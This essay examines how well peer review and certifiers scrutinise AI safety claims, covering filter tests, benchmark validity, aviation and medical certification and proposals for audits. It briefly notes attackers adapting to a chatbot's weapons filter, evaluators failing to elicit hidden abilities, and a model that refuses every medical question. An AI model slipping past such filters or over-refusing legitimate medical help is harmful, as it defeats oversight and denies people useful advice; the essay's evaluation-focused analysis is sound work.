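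A limited check can still be worthwhile. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers have unsound results. Reviewers rerun all the code and can't reproduce the published numbers for 20% of the unsound papers and 5% of the sound ones. That flags 60 unsound papers and 35 sound ones, so 63% of the flagged papers are unsound, more than twice the original rate. Asking those authors for an explanation would be a good use of reviewers' time. But 240 of the 905 papers that pass, or 27%, are also unsound, which is only slightly better than the original 30%.

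## Review norms for claims about AI safety

In the last example, 27% of the papers that passed the check still had unsound results. A conference can tolerate that error rate when a paper reports a slightly better image classifier. It is a bigger problem when a paper claims that an AI system won't help someone make a weapon, because the company that built the system may use the claim to justify releasing it.

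### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company builds a chatbot and adds a filter to block answers about making chemical weapons. The company could make four different claims about safety.

| Kind of claim | Example | How it could be wrong | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well on a test | The chatbot refused 294 of 300 dangerous requests | Real users word their requests differently | Conference papers and developers' reports |
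| A safeguard works | The filter stops dangerous answers that the chatbot would otherwise give | Attackers adapt to the filter | Conference papers and developers' reports |
| A dangerous ability is absent | Even without the filter, the chatbot can't guide a novice through the process | The testers failed to bring the ability out | Test methods in papers, results for new models in developers' reports |
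| A deployment is acceptable | The remaining risk is low enough to release the chatbot | People use it in ways the company didn't expect | Developers' reports |

Peer reviewers mostly see the first two kinds of claim. They may review a method for testing dangerous abilities, but developers usually publish the results for a new model themselves, on the day they release it. The fourth kind also depends on how much risk people should accept, which no experiment can settle.

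Even a perfect test score supports less than it seems to. Suppose the filter lets through none of 300 dangerous requests. If it really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 300 tests, *p* is about 1%. Someone who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker might do better by looking for the kinds of request the filter handles worst, which the 300 tests may not include.

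### What reviewers object to in AI safety papers

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) examined the reviews of 48 AI safety papers submitted to ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. The conferences accepted half of the papers. Language models split the reviews into 670 concerns, about 14 per paper, and recorded how the area chair treated each one after the rebuttal. Area chairs treated 79 of the concerns as reasons to reject, or about three per rejected paper.

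Jin collected the concerns to test AI reviewers and doesn't count them by topic, but describes some of them.

| Concern | Decision on the paper | How the area chair treated it |
|---|---|---|
| The authors tested their defence on only two language models | Rejected | Reason to reject |
| They compared it with too few other defences | Rejected | Reason to reject |
| The measure of an attack's success doesn't show whether it would cause real harm | Rejected | Reason to reject |
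| Scoring an AI agent step by step may miss the overall effect | Accepted | Resolved in the rebuttal |
| The benchmark covers only four web environments | Accepted | Tolerated as a limitation |
| It is unclear what simulated tests reveal about real-world risk | Accepted | Tolerated as a limitation |

The third and fourth concerns are very similar, since both are about whether a score reflects the eventual outcome, but only one contributed to a paper's rejection. The accepted paper had acknowledged the limitation, so both area chairs may have been right. But readers can't infer from acceptance that a test predicts real harm.

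A benchmark that measures how well AI can do AI research received a spotlight, a mark of distinction, at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Reviewers pointed out that its tasks were small and that it measured only full automation, so it could miss an agent able to do 90% of the work. These limits are reasonable for a first benchmark, but they would matter much more if a developer later used a low score to argue that its model couldn't speed up AI research.

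The sample can't show what reviewers of safety papers usually say, because Jin selected only papers with detailed reviews and a clearly explained decision. A few of the 79 reasons to reject had nothing to do with the papers' contents. One reason an area chair gave was that the paper's reviewers hadn't joined the discussion.

The AI reviewers were better at finding problems than at judging their importance. A system running on Claude Opus found the most reasons to reject, 68% of them, but it also presented 49% of its concerns about accepted papers as reasons to reject. Some comments from the other systems could still be useful. For example, one system objected that a safety score of 55.0% was impossible because the paper's other figures implied at least 1 − 19/53 = 64.2%, a calculation an area chair could check in a minute.

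### Whether the tests measure what they claim

A test has construct validity if its scores support claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists check 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks for construct validity. All the papers had passed peer review at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

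| What the benchmark paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and the problem was common in alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. "Harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. A model that refuses every medical question would look harmless under one definition and harmful under another, because some patients would go without useful advice.

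Reusing old material can also distort a test. Many benchmarks borrow questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators. Examiners chose easy numbers for those exams, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers tend to report benchmark scores as if they were abilities.

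When a paper claims that a dangerous ability is absent, the review's most useful advice is to study the errors. Bean and colleagues give the example of Phuong and colleagues, who ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave. With one attempt per task, the researchers might have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do the tasks.

The percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two specialists read, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers use for their own safety claims.

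### What certifiers ask for

Aviation, driving and medicine have ways of assessing safety evidence that don't depend on peer review. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Applicants have to define the conditions in which their system will operate and test it throughout that range. For example, a team that planned to use a camera system for landings in fog would need to test it in fog.

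EASA also wants records that conference reviewers seldom see. Applicants document the training, trace each dataset to its source and keep the test data separate. If they change the model after disappointing test results, they may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to make decisions. That rule would prevent the kind of tuning on test data that inflated many medical results.

Applicants also have to estimate how much worse the model could do in operation than in training. One formula in the guidance gives an upper limit for this gap:

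*gap < √((d × ln(2n / d) + ln(1 / δ)) / n)*

*n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold. With ten million training images, *d* at one million and δ at 5%, the limit is 0.55. A model that misread 1% of its training images could misread 56% in flight without breaking the guarantee. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images.

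EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality implies that with 10,000 independent test images, the measured error rate will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter.

At first, EASA will not accept models that keep learning in service, or any machine learning in the components whose failure would be most dangerous. Once a system is flying, the applicant has to collect data to check that the assumptions behind its approval still hold.

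Much of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. It has since consulted on a third version of the guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

For self-driving cars, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars are safe in one city in dry weather. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the cars detect pedestrians at night, and give test results for each. It would also list its assumptions.

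Edge Case Research (2020), a company that worked on the standard, describes how developers then use safety performance indicators to check those assumptions on the road. Suppose the robotaxi company assumed that each car would meet unmapped roadworks once a month, but each car actually meets them every day. The company then has to revisit its argument, even if nobody has crashed.

UL 4600 "is not a test", according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have an unsafe car, and The Robot Report quotes a warning that conformance "is not a guarantee". According to UL, the 2022 edition revised the requirements for safety cases and independent assessment. Following the standard is voluntary, but ULSE, UL's standards organisation, describes a US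 bill that would require a safety case for automated trucks and make manufacturers show that the trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI programs as medical devices. The developer states the program's purpose and intended patients, and submits evidence of its performance. Most of these programs reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't always require a new clinical trial. A developer that expects to update its model can ask the FDA to approve the planned changes, and the tests for them, in advance. After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused.

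| | Conference reviewers | Certifiers and safety assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whatever the authors choose to describe | A stated range, with tests to cover it |
| Records | The paper, sometimes with code | Data sources, training records, test results and sometimes audits |
| Independence | Usually strong, but the authors design the tests | A public authority at EASA and the FDA, independent assessors under UL 4600 |
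| Power | They can recommend rejection, but the authors can submit elsewhere | EASA and the FDA can keep a product off the market |
| Follow-up | Usually none after the final version | Monitoring in use |

Nobody seems to have given the same flawed evidence to certifiers and conference reviewers, so there is no measure of how much these advantages help. Certifiers also have far fewer cases to assess. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to *Position*, and couldn't examine each one as closely as certifiers examine an aircraft component. The conference could borrow some of the certifiers' requirements for the small share of papers that make safety claims.

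### What authors could provide

The easiest change would be for authors to add a paragraph stating the scope of each claim, including the model version, the safeguards in use and the languages tested. The company would say that its March version, with the filter on, refused 294 of 300 requests in English, instead of calling the chatbot safe. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities also ask what a system should not be used for, which authors could usefully state too. But authors may treat the scope statement as a formality, as many did with the EMNLP checklist, and readers may remember only the word "safe". Reviewers would have to check the title and abstract against the scope statement, as the pathology reviewer did with the claims about CONCH.

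Authors could also test their systems on questions somebody else wrote. A team that designs both a filter and its test knows what the filter detects, and may write requests that it catches easily. Language models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Somebody has to write the new questions, keep them secret and replace them when they leak, which is expensive. A shared test can also mislead a whole field, as the nuScenes planning test did, and there may be no outside test yet for a new danger. A sensible rule would require an outside test where one exists and let authors add their own.

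Reporting uncertainty takes little effort, yet only 16% of the benchmark papers did it. A company that saw no failures in 300 tests can add that the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. Failed tests are harder to get published. If a team tries five versions of a filter and reports only the best, part of its score is luck, as it is when a medical team reports the best of 50 settings. Reviewers can't know about the other four versions unless the team discloses them. Describing failures in detail can also help attackers, so authors could publish the number and general type of failures and show the details only to reviewers.

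Those reviewers could check much more if they had the raw results, as Hicsonmez and colleagues propose for computer vision. For the chatbot, this would be a file with every request, every answer and the verdict on each. The raw results matter because the verdicts often come from language models. In one accepted paper in Jin's collection, the automated judge's verdicts agreed very little with people's. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, a reviewer who reads 30 randomly chosen answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰).

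Checking raw results for every NeurIPS 2025 submission would have taken between 1,800 and 21,600 hours, at five minutes to an hour per paper, which is another reason to start with safety claims. The main risk is that a file of raw results could be dangerous. For example, a collection of a chatbot's best answers about chemical weapons should not be stored on a server that thousands of reviewers can reach. For such papers, one vetted reviewer could inspect the file on the company's premises and report to the others.

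### What conferences could change

Before publishing a paper, conferences could check that its authors have kept their commitments. The STAI-X conference showed that this can work on a small scale by holding back papers until their authors had dealt with its requests. The evidence that authors break promises elsewhere is weaker. In Jin's collection, area chairs considered 170 concerns resolved, but 40 of the fixes were missing from the PDFs Jin checked. For rejected papers, however, the PDF was usually the original submission, which predates any fixes.

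Checking nearly 12 commitments per paper would be too much work. The area chair could instead mark the one or two that acceptance depends on, such as a promised test on a second language model, and look for them in the camera-ready version. Authors might respond by promising less. That would do little harm if they now promise experiments they can't finish, but some useful additions would disappear too.

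A safety paper also needs reviewers who understand the danger as well as the methods. For the chatbot, a chemist could judge whether an answer would help a novice, and a statistician could judge whether 300 requests were enough. The trials at Medicina Clínica support adding a statistician, at least to make reporting clearer. A chemist would be harder to find, because machine learning conferences already struggle to match papers to reviewers. *Position* reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, told reviewers for its 2026 meeting to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise.

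*Position* proposes a market in which researchers earn one point for a standard review and could spend 50 to have an extra expert review their own paper. This would help authors who think reviewers have misunderstood their borderline paper. It wouldn't help much with safety, because authors who suspect a flaw in their work have little reason to spend points on having someone find it. The area chair should call in the expert instead.

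Peer review will still miss some flaws, and researchers who find them need somewhere to publish. Some have proposed that machine learning conferences create a separate track for refutations. Correction can be slow without a quick way to publish them, as with the brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts, which its authors retracted three years after Körding told them about the problems. A refutation of a safety claim would be of little use after three years, because the developer would probably have replaced the model.

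Refutations need careful review too. Some apparent refutations of ICML 2026 papers were wrong. If a conference publishes a mistaken refutation, a developer might drop a safeguard that works. The original authors should therefore be able to reply, and both sides should work from the same raw results. These steps make a refutation more work to review than an ordinary paper.

Conferences could also show reviewers of safety papers the reviews from earlier rejections. Many researchers would dislike this. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 41% of respondents ranked bias against resubmitted papers as the most important effect of open reviewing. Rejecting a paper because another conference did would be unfair, but if an earlier reviewer found that a filter's test questions were also in its training data, the next reviewers should know. A conference could pass on only specific factual objections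 and the authors' answers, and leave out the scores and the decision.

### Closed models and outside auditors

These norms help little if nobody outside the developer can examine the model. Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can send them requests but can't download them. A developer can change a closed model without telling anyone, and a reviewer who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different version. Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since publishing it could let competitors copy their methods or help people misuse a dangerous ability.

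Another obstacle is that peer review takes months, and few companies will delay releasing a model for that long. One solution is to review the method and the result separately. Researchers could submit a test for dangerous abilities to a conference well before anyone needs it, and assessors could then apply the published test to each new model in days or weeks. Reviewers would have time to find flaws in the test, such as measuring only whether a model can fully automate a task.

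Independent assessors could sign confidentiality agreements and see what conference reviewers can't, including the model without its safeguards, the failed tests and the training records. EASA advises authorities to settle early what documents and audit access they will need. Such assessments are expensive, and few people are qualified to do them. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the assessor's work. At a minimum, the assessor could publish what it examined, how long it had, what the company refused to show it and whether the company could edit the report.

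A company that chooses and pays its assessor can choose a lenient one. Rotating assessors, or letting a public body assign them, would reduce this problem but might slow the work.

What the assessor examines also matters. An auditor who checks a company's internal controls, rather than testing its model, could confirm that the company followed its own procedure for testing the chatbot's filter without finding out whether the filter works. And an auditor hired under a voluntary arrangement would have no legal power to stop a release, unlike EASA with an aircraft.

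AI developers could also write safety cases, as companies that follow UL 4600 do for self-driving cars. If the chatbot company had to finish its safety case before release, a review could still change the decision to release the chatbot. But a company that sets this requirement for itself can also relax it, and outsiders can judge a safety case only if the company shows them the evidence.

The safety case would also need to state its assumptions. For example, if it assumed that the filter was switched on for every user, the company could keep checking that it was.
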